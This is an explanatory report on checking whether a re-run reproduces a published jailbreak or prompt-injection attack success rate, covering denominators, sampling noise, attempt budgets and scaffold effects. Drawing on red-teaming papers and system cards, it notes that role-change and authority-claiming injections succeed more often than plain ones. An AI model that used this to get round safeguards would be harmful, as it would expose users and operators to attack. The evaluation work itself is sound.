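# Testing whether a re-run reproduces a published attack success rate

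## What an attack success rate is and what it means to reproduce one

An attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful requests on which an attack gets an AI system to do what it should refuse. Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. Researchers and developers then look for ways around that training, called jailbreaks, and report how often each one works. They report similar percentages for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model processes. Researchers publish these rates to compare attacks, and developers publish them to show that a new model resists attack better than the last one did.

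Someone who re-runs a published attack and gets a different success rate has to decide whether the difference is meaningful. That depends on how the published rate was produced.

### The parts of the number

Suppose a team wants to know how well an attack works on a chatbot, the *target model*. The team draws up 50 harmful tasks, called *requests*, that the chatbot ought to refuse. The attack rewords each request, and the team sends each reworded version to the chatbot once. Each response from the target model to a request is an *attempt*. K is the number of attempts the team allows per request, so here K is 1.

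A *judge* then labels each response as a success or a failure. The judge can be one or more people, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a second language model with written instructions. The *scaffold* is everything the team puts around the target model: the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message), any tools, the message format, the retries after an error, and the limit on turns. In this case the judge labels 36 of the 50 responses as successes, so the ASR is 36/50, or 72%.

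Fifty requests is a realistic size. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on 50 requests for each of three models. They also give the common general form of the rate, which is the share of tested requests for which at least one of up to K responses passes the judge. If the invented team had allowed ten attempts per request, it might have collected 500 responses, but the denominator would still be 50. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate is the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked.

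A change to any of these parts can move the percentage while the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The scaffold can also affect the result. In its system card for the later Claude Opus 5 (the developer's document describing its tests of the model), Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has no single ASR, and the 72% in the invented case applies to the whole combination of requests, attack, attempts, scaffold, settings and judge.

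### Why a second run rarely gives 36 again

If the same team repeats the test the next day with nothing changed, it should not expect to get exactly 36 again. A language model normally produces text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of weighted options, so it may refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. Fixing the random seed only partly helps. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which re-created 30 published attacks, used fixed seeds or deterministic settings wherever possible and still warned that models behind a provider's interface may behave nondeterministically.

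Suppose, for simplicity, that every request has a 72% chance of success. The probability that a second run of 50 requests gives exactly 36 successes is then about 12.5%. About 27% of runs would differ from 36 by at least four successes, or 8 percentage points. Roughly 96% of runs would give between 30 and 42 successes, or rates from 60% to 84%. A re-run that gets 64% instead of the published 72% is therefore not enough on its own to show a real difference.

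Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success for each of 100 real requests and found that it varied, with some requests close to zero. This variation makes the count somewhat steadier when a re-run uses the same requests. Suppose 25 of the 50 requests always succeed, 5 never do, and the other 20 succeed 55% of the time. The expected count is still 36, and the chance of hitting it exactly rises to about 18%. The second run would be certain to give 36 only if every request either always succeeded or always failed. A fresh set of 50 requests makes the count less steady, because chance then affects which requests are in the set as well as how the model responds.

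Statisticians call this variation sampling noise, and it affects the published 36 as much as the second count. Both counts are used to estimate an underlying rate that nobody observes, which is the average the team would get if it could repeat the procedure endlessly. A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that indicates how far away the underlying rate may lie. The method for computing a 95% interval would capture the underlying rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. The interval narrows as the number of requests grows. A percentage is therefore hard to use without the number of requests, since 72% of 50 is much weaker evidence about the underlying rate than 72% of 5,000.

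### Three questions behind "does it reproduce?"

People who ask whether a result reproduces may have different tests in mind, and official definitions of the term differ. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. "Replicability" requires new data on the same question, and "generalizability" requires a different context or population. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to computing papers whose results others have confirmed, defines the terms differently. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' code and materials, and "replicated" when the group develops its own. Until that year ACM used the two words the other way round, so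 the same word can have opposite meanings on badges from 2019 and 2021.

An ASR also fits the National Academies' scheme awkwardly. Recounting 36 successes from a file of saved labels is reproduction by their definition. Sending the 50 requests to the model again produces new responses, which are new data, so even a re-run of identical code counts as replication. It is safer to state what the tester kept and changed than to rely on either term.

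**Do the same code and the same model give the same number?** The tester reuses the authors' requests, attack code, scaffold, judge and model version to check whether the reported procedure produces the reported figure. Computer-systems researchers routinely run such checks. Under the rules in sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, reviewers run the authors' materials on the same or a comparable setup and must get results consistent with the paper's main claims, "within the allowed tolerance". If an ASR differs from the published figure by more than noise can explain, the authors may have made an error or left out a setting, or the provider may have changed the model without changing its name. A match doesn't rule out bugs in the code, because both runs share them. For example, a judge that mistakes some refusals for successes will inflate the ASR in both runs.

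**Does an independent re-implementation give the same number?** To test the published description itself, the tester writes the attack and the scaffold anew from it, keeping only the model, the requests and the definition of success. Across the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues re-created, the success rate differed from the published one by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ignoring direction. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Overshoots and undershoots nearly cancelled, so the mean signed difference was only +0.26 points.

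Outsiders who want to check a developer's claim usually have to re-implement the test, because they seldom have the developer's internal code. For example, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%. To confirm these figures, an outsider has to build a run with the same numbers of attempts, and has to know how many requests each percentage is based on before interpreting the gap between 0.2% and 0.5%. There are many such claims to check, because most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A failed re-implementation is harder to interpret than a failed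 re-run, because the claim may be wrong or the new code may differ from the original in some undocumented detail.

**Does a new model have the same rate as the one published?** Here the tester deliberately changes the model and tries to keep everything else the same. This helps track safety across model versions. A "no" doesn't discredit anyone, since a developer who has strengthened a model's refusals hopes to see the rate fall from 72%. One-off tests can't provide such a record, and *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post about Concordia AI's monitoring platform, gives this as a reason for building one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, follows the same idea. Gray Swan runs new releases on its own benchmarks and, for chemical and biological misuse, publishes each model's chance of being broken in one attempt,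 which keeps the number of attempts fixed across releases.

If a tester cannot get close to 72% on the old model, they won't know whether a lower rate on the new one comes from better refusals or from a weaker copy of the attack. To check for this, the tester does a control run, which puts the originally tested model through the new setup.

A re-run can pass any of these tests without producing an identical number. The National Academies ask for consistency "given the level of uncertainty inherent in the system", and ACM asks for agreement "with stated precision". Neither can set a numerical limit for a particular attack, so the tester has to choose a tolerance band, which is the largest difference between two rates that still counts as a match.

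### Random error and systematic differences

Two runs can disagree because of random error or systematic error, and more data reduces only the random error. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner".

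Sampling noise is random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of requests. If the underlying rate is 72%, a run of 50 requests typically lands about 6 percentage points from it, a run of 200 about 3 points, and a run of 5,000 about 0.6. To reduce the noise, the tester has to add requests, or repeat the complete procedure and average the results. Raising K gives the attacker more chances on each request, so it changes the quantity being measured.

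Running more conversations does not remove a difference caused by test conditions. The networking company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had an ASR of 88%, which fell by more than 40 points when the testers switched on its reasoning mode. If one team tested with reasoning on and another with it off, more conversations would only make each team more confident in a different figure.

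More data can make an unwary reader more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose the tester in the invented case leaves out the original system prompt, and the underlying rate without it is 60%. With 50 requests, the interval is wide enough to show that the result is imprecise. With 5,000, the tester measures this different setup precisely, getting a rate very close to 60% with a narrow interval, which a reader could mistake for firm proof that the published 72% was wrong. The National Academies make the general point with arrows on an archery target, which can cluster tightly and still be far from the bull's-eye.

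Systematic differences can also cancel out. A re-implementation with a weaker attack and a more lenient judge may match the published 72% by accident, and no confidence interval will reveal this. The tester therefore has to compare the conditions of the two runs even when the percentages agree.

### The order of work

The steps of a re-run follow from this, and their order matters.

1. Read the published figure. The tester establishes the count behind the percentage (36 of 50), the number of attempts, the judge, the model version and the settings.
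2. Match the conditions and the judge. Whatever remains unmatched becomes a possible systematic difference, and the tester writes it down as one.
3. Fix the rule and the sample size. The tester chooses the tolerance band and the number of requests before seeing any result, because afterwards it is too easy to find a band that gives the welcome answer.
4. Run a control on the originally tested model. If the original model is also the only model in question, this run is the test itself.
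5. Run the test on the new model, with everything else as it was in the control.
6. Give a verdict. The rates match, or they do not, or the data are too few to tell. With 50 requests and a narrow tolerance band, the tester should be ready for the last of these.

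## Working out what the published figure measured

In the invented case, the second team knows that the published 72% came from 36 successes on 50 requests, with one attempt each, which is all it needs. Real papers and system cards often give less detail. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreaking literature and found that authors often define the rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the code they release. The tester has to reconstruct that calculation before planning a run, or the re-run may measure something different from the published figure.

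### Six details to recover

The tester should look for six details in the table notes, captions and appendices as well as the main text.

1. The count and the denominator, meaning how many successes out of how many trials. Authors may drop items after an error or a timeout, which leaves a denominator smaller than the advertised test set.
2. The unit. Suppose the invented team draws ten responses to each of its 50 requests, and 90 of the 500 responses succeed, spread over 36 requests. It could report 18% (of responses) or 72% (of requests).
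3. The number of attempts, and what an attempt was. It may be a repeat of one prompt, a different attack from a fixed list, or a revision by an attacker who learns from each failure.
4. The stopping rule. Some attacks move on to the next request after a success, so the log holds few responses to easy requests and many to hard ones. If half of 50 requests succeed every time and half never do, ten allowed attempts produce 25 successes in 275 responses, or 9%. A single attempt at each request would have succeeded on 50%.
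5. The choice of response. The judge may label every response, or a separate program may pick the most promising one and pass only that to the judge.
6. The treatment of repeated runs. Authors who ran the attack several times, or under several settings, may report the average, the best run, or the share of requests on which any run succeeded.

In its browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic calculated the attack success rate as a share of the attacks that the model encountered, which readers can easily mistake for a share of test environments. An adaptive attacker, one that changes its approach in response to failures, had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported success rates of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, and each bar in its chart covers about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Anthropic explained in the system card that it chose this denominator because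 models navigate the environments differently and so encounter different numbers of attacks. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 129 environments selected so that the model always views the attack, which gives every model the same denominator.

### Checking the count

A success rate from a single run is a whole number of successes divided by a whole number of trials, so the tester can check whether a reported percentage is possible. For example, a reported rate of 83.9% on 100 requests cannot be a plain count, because 83 successes give 83.0% and 84 give 84.0%.

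The authors may have dropped some requests. Among denominators up to 100, only 31, 56, 62, 87 and 93 can give 83.9% after rounding, so the figure may represent 78 successes on 93 requests, or 73 on 87. The authors may also have averaged several runs. If every run had 100 requests, it would take at least seven runs for the average to round to 83.9%, so a footnote mentioning "three runs" would not explain the figure.

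The same arithmetic works on the refusal rates that Anthropic publishes for a set of 112 malicious computer-use tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 88.39% of them, which is 99 of 112. In the later Opus 5 card, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 81.70%, or 91.5 of 112. A single run can't produce a half count, but 183 out of 224 gives the same rate, and Anthropic states that it averaged results with and without the model's thinking mode. The 84.68% for Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't match any count out of 224, where the nearest possible rates are 84.38% and 84.82%. It does match 94 out of 111, so one task may have been left out, but the figure alone can't confirm this.

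The check sometimes recovers a missing denominator. The Opus 4.5 card has a table of attacks on coding tasks in which the rates after 200 attempts are 10.0%, 17.5%, 70.0% and 87.5%. The smallest denominator that fits all four is 40, and the Opus 5 card confirms that the current version of the test has 40 scenarios (requests, in this report's terms). The same table has a one-attempt rate of 0.3%. One success in 40 would be 2.5%, so the one-attempt column must be an average over many more attempts, with a different denominator from the 200-attempt column.

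A percentage that fits a given number of trials proves little by itself, since 72% could be 18 of 25, 36 of 50 or 72 of 100. The check also weakens as the number of trials grows, and from 1,000 trials upward every percentage with one decimal place is possible.

### What the rate estimates

These details determine the *estimand*, the quantity that a measured rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense only if their estimands are comparable, a condition they call conceptual coherence. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a problem that recruiting more patients would not fix. Their second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to be a sound measurement of its estimand, which depends partly on the judge's errors.

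Their main example comes from an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. Huang's team reported that its own attack succeeded on 89% of requests and that a rival, GCG, succeeded on 31%. For GCG, the team generated one response per request. For its own attack, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, the team generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge labelled that one.

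The 89% is thus close to the chance of at least one success in 392 samples, while the 31% is the chance of success in a single sample. If a request has a 1% chance of success per sample, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 chances, using 392 of the 500 prompt versions its search produces.

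They then re-ran the experiment on the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each setting. The 13B model's one-sample success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but even a small chance of success per response makes at least one success in 49 likely. For a single sample, the re-run mostly contradicts the conclusion of Huang's team that some settings make the model more vulnerable.

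In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. Chu's team had reported a 31% success rate for these plain requests with one sample each. When Chouldechova's team drew 50 samples per request at a temperature of 2.0, at least one response succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's comparison reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

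The gap between 83% and 88% means little because the two teams used different judges. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful (one was for tips on using adult dating apps). Still, repeated sampling alone produced a higher rate than most of the jailbreaks did. A tester who re-runs one of those jailbreaks with a single attempt should expect a much lower figure, even if the original work was sound.

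Chouldechova and colleagues also catalogue the quantities that papers report as an ASR. The table restates them in plain words.

| Estimand | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|
| One attempt | The chance that a single response to a randomly chosen request succeeds |
| Any of K responses | The chance that at least one of K responses to the same prompt succeeds |
| Any of several attack versions | The chance that at least one version of the attack succeeds on a request |
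| Any of several settings | The chance that the attack succeeds under at least one model setting |
| Best single version, new requests | The success rate of the version that works best overall, on requests that played no part in developing it |
| Best single version, same requests | The success rate of the best version, on the requests that the authors used to develop it |

The last rate tends to overstate an attack's success, because the highest of several noisy results is usually high partly by chance. Papers can also use the same label for different estimands. Chu's team used "Top-1" for success by any version on a given request, whereas the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack used it for the single version with the highest overall rate.

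The choice of summary can change the number a great deal. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the PAIR attack on 100 requests against the open model Mistral-7B. They tested nine combinations, using three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. The best combination succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average over all nine was 39.7%. With three rounds, 88% of requests had at least one template that succeeded. For a second attack with 36 settings, the best setting reached 81% and the average was 16%, but every request had at least one setting that succeeded. A paper could legitimately report any of these figures as "the ASR".

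### From one attempt to many

If the published figure allowed ten attempts and the tester can afford only one, it is tempting to convert between them with a formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

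With p = 0.05 and ten attempts, this gives 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The formula is correct for one request with a fixed p, but it overestimates the ASR when p is an average over requests that differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.10 for half the requests and 0 for the rest. The average p is 0.05, for which the formula predicts an ASR of 40% after ten attempts. But the vulnerable half succeed with probability 1 − 0.90^10, about 65%, and the other half never do, so the expected ASR is 33%. After 100 attempts, the formula predicts 99%, while the true figure levels off at 50%. Extra attempts do not raise the ASR when they go to requests that have already succeeded or never will.

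As long as attempts are independent, the formula gives a ceiling for the K-attempt rate. The curve of K-attempt success against p bends downward, so its value at the average p is never below the average of its values across requests (Jensen's inequality). The formula is exact only if every request is equally hard.

Real requests vary widely in difficulty. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, ran each of 21 scenarios 50 times against the open model gpt-oss-20b in its baseline test. The success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios and below 20% in nine, three of which had no successes.

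The attempts may also not be independent. If the model's settings make it deterministic, sending the same prompt ten times produces the same response each time, so the ten-attempt rate equals the one-attempt rate. An attacker who learns from failures may be more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, which can push the true rate above the formula's result.

### Testing the formula on Claude models

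Before using these figures, the tester needs to know which test produced them, and secondary accounts differ. In an article comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing, VentureBeat first presented them as the results of adaptive attacks on coding tasks, then gave the one-attempt rate of 4.7% as a score on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The system card shows that the figures come from ART, which Anthropic describes as the test with one, ten and a hundred attempts. ART's attacks came from a fixed pool that people had written in an earlier competition, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. The attacks were not adapted to Opus 4.5, and the benchmark covers tool use in general, not just coding.

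The card shows the ART results only as charts. Programmer Simon Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) gives the numbers from the chart in Anthropic's launch announcement, which also covers four other models. The formula columns below start from each model's one-attempt rate.

| Model (thinking mode on) | 1 attempt, reported | 10 attempts, reported | 10 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, reported | 100 attempts, formula |
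|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every case, which is expected if some targets are much harder than others. The Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly match a simple split in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of targets and no chance on the rest. This split gives expected rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The same kind of split fits Gemini 3 Pro badly (it predicts 71% after ten attempts, against 60.7% reported), so target difficulty probably varies more gradually for that model.

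The denominator behind the 63.0% is also unclear. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which introduced ART, describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks aimed at 44 target behaviours. No number of successes out of 44 gives 63.0%, since 27 gives 61.4% and 28 gives 63.6%. Gray Swan may have used a different set of targets for the chart or averaged over many random draws of attacks. Checking a newer model would not help, because Anthropic has since stopped reporting ART on the grounds that its models were at or near the best possible score.

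In the adaptive coding test, where the count check pointed to 40 scenarios, Anthropic reported success rates for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking of 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for an attacker with 200 attempts, where the formula predicts 45%. Without extended thinking, the reported rates were 0.7% and 17.5%, against a prediction of 75% for 200 attempts. The attacker's ability to learn could have pushed the results above the formula's predictions, but the unevenness between scenarios evidently mattered more.

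Claude Opus 5 allows a cleaner test because Anthropic published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. With thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded on coding tasks and 0.54% on computer-use tasks, again with 200 attempts per scenario. At these rates, the formula gives at least one success in 67% of coding scenarios and 66% of computer-use scenarios. But the attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios (32.5%) and only one of 14 computer-use scenarios (7%), which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts.

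The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Changes this small may be noise, but a reader who saw only one measure could misjudge how the other changed.

Calculating a one-attempt success rate from a multi-attempt rate is also unreliable. A tester who had only the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 would calculate a one-attempt rate of 1.0%, less than a quarter of the reported 4.7%. The tester should therefore run as many attempts as the authors did.

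A tester who has saved a label for every response can also use a run with many attempts per request to calculate the ASR for fewer attempts. Suppose a request has n responses, of which c succeeded. The chance that K responses picked at random from the n include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With two successes in ten responses, the chance for K = 5 is 78%. Averaging this chance over the requests gives the K-attempt ASR without assuming that all requests are equally hard. The method works for repeats of one prompt or random draws from a fixed pool, but not for an adaptive attacker, because the order of the attempts then matters.

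### When the details are missing

The tester should start by asking the authors for their log, which is more useful than a clarification. If the log records the request, attempt number, setting and label for each response, the tester can calculate most of the rates in the catalogue and see which one matches the published figure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that reanalysis is often impossible without such detailed records, so they had to run their own experiments.

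If the code is public, the tester can check the lines that compute the final percentage to see whether the program averages over attempts or takes the maximum, whether it stops at the first success, and whether a failed call counts as a refusal or is left out of the denominator. Default values in the code may differ from those in the paper, so a command or configuration file from the actual run is better evidence of the settings used.

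When neither route works, the tester can bracket the published figure by calculating the rate under each plausible reading. Suppose a paper reports 72% on 50 requests and mentions "ten attempts" without explanation. The tester runs all ten attempts on every request, even after one succeeds, and saves every label. In this invented run, 41% of all responses succeed, the best of the ten passes through the requests reaches 48%, and 74% of requests have at least one success.

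Only the last rate is near 72%. This doesn't establish that the authors meant that reading or that their result holds up, because with three rates to compare, one could land near the published figure by luck. The tester should list the readings before the run, then report that the result is consistent with the paper if its authors counted any success in ten attempts, but inconsistent under the other two readings. If all three rates had been far from 72%, the result would have been inconsistent with the paper under every reading.

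Sometimes the range of possible readings is too wide to test a re-run against. If a paper on PAIR did not specify whether its figure was a best, an average or a combined rate, the results from Maple and colleagues suggest that the readings could run from about 40% to 88% on the same model, and almost any re-run would agree with one of them. The tester should then declare the published figure untestable as it stands and report the new rate with its own count, denominator and number of attempts, so that the next team can check it.

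## Matching the requests, the attack, the scaffold and the model settings

Once the tester knows what a published figure estimates, they need to build a run that estimates the same thing. Papers seldom list every condition that affects the result, so the tester has to find the rest in the authors' code or guess. A wrong guess can raise or lower the rate without any sign of which setting is responsible.

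### How close careful matching gets

In Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues used language models to re-create 30 published attacks. One model planned the code from the paper, a second wrote it, and a third checked it against the plan line by line. For 22 attacks the models also had the original code, and for the other eight they had only the paper. The team picked one result from each paper, usually for the most recent GPT model, and matched the dataset, the target model, the attack's parameters and, where feasible, the judge. Three papers had relied on human judges, whom the team replaced with GPT-4o.

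The paper lists a gap for every attack, but three of the gaps do not equal the difference between the published and reproduced rates beside them. For TrojFill, the rates are 97.0% published and 87.5% reproduced, a gap of −9.5 points, but the table lists −6.3. Recalculating all 30 gaps from the rates leaves the mean gap close to zero and raises the mean absolute gap only slightly, to 5.9 points. The reproduced rate was above the published rate for fourteen attacks, below it for fourteen, and equal to it for two. The two rates were within 5 points of each other for eighteen attacks and more than 10 points apart for six.

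Much of this scatter could be noise. Twenty-three of the attacks used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 16 of their reproduced rates are even-numbered whole percentages, as they would be with 50 requests. If both runs of every attack had 50 requests and an underlying success rate of 85%, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 6 points, and about five of the 30 gaps would exceed 10 points. Gaps of 16 points or more are harder to explain this way, because chance would produce about one among the 30 and there were three.

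A one-sided repair step also helped bring the mean gap close to zero. When a re-created attack fell more than 10 points short, a second coding agent looked for the cause, patched the code and ran the test again. The team reports that this narrowed the mean gap on six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. The agent did not do this for the four attacks that overshot by more than 10 points. Averaged over all 30 attacks, the repairs raised the mean gap by about 1.7 points, so without them it would have been roughly −1.5.

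If a tester debugs only the disappointing results, the measured success rate will drift upward in the same way. It is better to check the code against the original before looking at the success rate, and to look for faults whether the rate is above or below the published one. A tester who repairs the code after a bad result should report the rates from before and after the repair.

### The requests

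Two runs can use the same dataset but different requests from it. Seven of the re-created attacks used JailbreakBench, another public set of harmful requests. Their published rates are all whole numbers, such as 73% and 79%, which fits 100 requests. The reproduced rates include 78.1%, 87.5% and 90.6%, which are impossible with 100 requests but fit 25, 28 and 29 successes out of 32. Six of the seven reproduced rates fit 32 requests, and the seventh, 83.9%, fits 26 out of 31. The re-runs therefore probably covered about a third of the requests behind the published figures. A random third would make the comparison noisier but not biased, whereas using the first 32 on the list could bias it, because they might all come from one or two categories of harm.

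The mix of requests matters because some are much easier to attack than others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, ran prompt injections against AI agents that browse the web. Attacks adapted to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.6% of tasks that only required corrupting the agent's answer, but on only 7.9% of tasks that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message. The overall rate was 30.7%, which implies that about 70% of the tasks were the easier kind. With an even split, the overall rate for the same model and attack would have been 24.2%.

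Datasets also change while keeping the same name. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran hijacking tests with AgentDojo, an open-source framework for testing whether prompt injections can take over an agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that CAISI fixed bugs in the standard scenarios and added new attacker goals. Scores from the corrected version are not directly comparable with scores from the original, even where the scenario names are the same. CAISI also found that attack success varied widely between tasks. The average across five tasks was 57%, but some had rates well above that and others well below.

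To match the requests, the tester needs the dataset version and the list of request identifiers. If the authors released only part of their set, the tester can ask them for the success or failure label on each request and recalculate the published rate on the public part. Without those labels, the missing requests could explain any gap between the published rate and the re-run. When the two runs use different mixes of requests, the rates within each category of harm are typically similar but the overall rates differ. The tester can then weight the new category rates by the original mix and compare the overall rates again.

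### The attack and its budget

A paper may leave out details that its attack needs to work. Fang and colleagues built five attacks twice to measure this, once from the paper's text alone and once with the official code as well. They report mean success rates of 66.5% from text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The text-only rates below come from subtracting each attack's reported gain, so their mean differs slightly from the reported mean.

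| Attack | Published | Text only | Text and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

Compared with the text-only versions, the official code raised the success rate of all five attacks. This brought GTA closer to its published rate but moved the other four further away. The team chose these five partly for their large overshoots, so they are not typical. Across all 30 attacks, those built with code averaged 2.0 points above the published rate and those built from text averaged 4.5 points below it. Ignoring direction, the average gaps were similar (6.2 and 5.2 points). Having the code therefore seems mainly to prevent the rebuilt attack from being too weak. For example, the text-only copy of GTA, a multi-turn attack with a lot of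 supporting code, was much too weak.

The measured success rate also depends on the person or system doing the re-implementation. GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46% when the team replaced the language model that planned the re-implementation, even though the paper, the official code and the target model stayed the same. With no planning step, the rate was 94%. A low rate from one re-implementation of a complicated attack is therefore weak evidence against the published rate.

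The tester can check whether the copy is faithful by comparing its intermediate steps with the original's. Fang's team did this for an attack that rewrites a request until the model complies, up to 20 times. They ran the original and the copy on three requests. Both succeeded on the same two and used up all 20 rewrites on the third. On one of the successes, the original needed one rewrite and the copy three, which is unremarkable for a random process. For another attack, the team checked that 50 generated prompts all had the intended structure. With such checks, the tester can find a broken copy before spending money on a full run.

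Passing a line-by-line audit does not guarantee a matching rate. The copy of ReNeLLM, another of the 30 attacks, scored 13 out of 16 and passed, but its success rate was 13.5 percentage points above the published one. One of the deductions was for using a fixed temperature, where the original code picks a new one for each call. This may have caused the higher rate, but nobody ran the copy with a varying temperature to check.

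Small changes of wording can matter too. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) injected instructions into 20 agent tasks for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and varied only the style in which the instruction addressed the agent. A plain instruction succeeded on 5 tasks, one that claimed authority on 12, and one that gave the agent a new role on 15. With 20 tasks per style, none of the alternatives differed significantly from the claim of authority. The gap between 5 and 15 is harder to attribute to chance. If those two styles had equal success rates, a gap at least this large would have a probability of about 0.4% by Fisher's exact test, although this pair is the most extreme of six. If a paper prints only one example of its attack, the tester should ask for the full set of templates.

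The attack's budget includes the attempts per request and any rounds of refinement, parallel branches and preliminary queries to the target model. Many attacks use a second language model to write or rewrite the prompts, and that helper model is part of the attack. The original helper for ABJ came from a provider that was no longer available, so Fang's team substituted GPT-4o-mini. A newer helper may write better attack prompts or refuse to write them. The tester can detect refusals by counting the requests that never produced a usable attack prompt.

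### The system prompt, the message format and the tools

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest controlled study of the scaffold, measures safety more broadly than an ASR does. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis in advance, and collected 60,112 scored responses from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Only 125 of the 2,617 test items were requests that a model ought to refuse, so the effects below do not translate directly into changes in an ASR.

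Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and may call simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, well within the ±2-point tolerance that Gringras had registered. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

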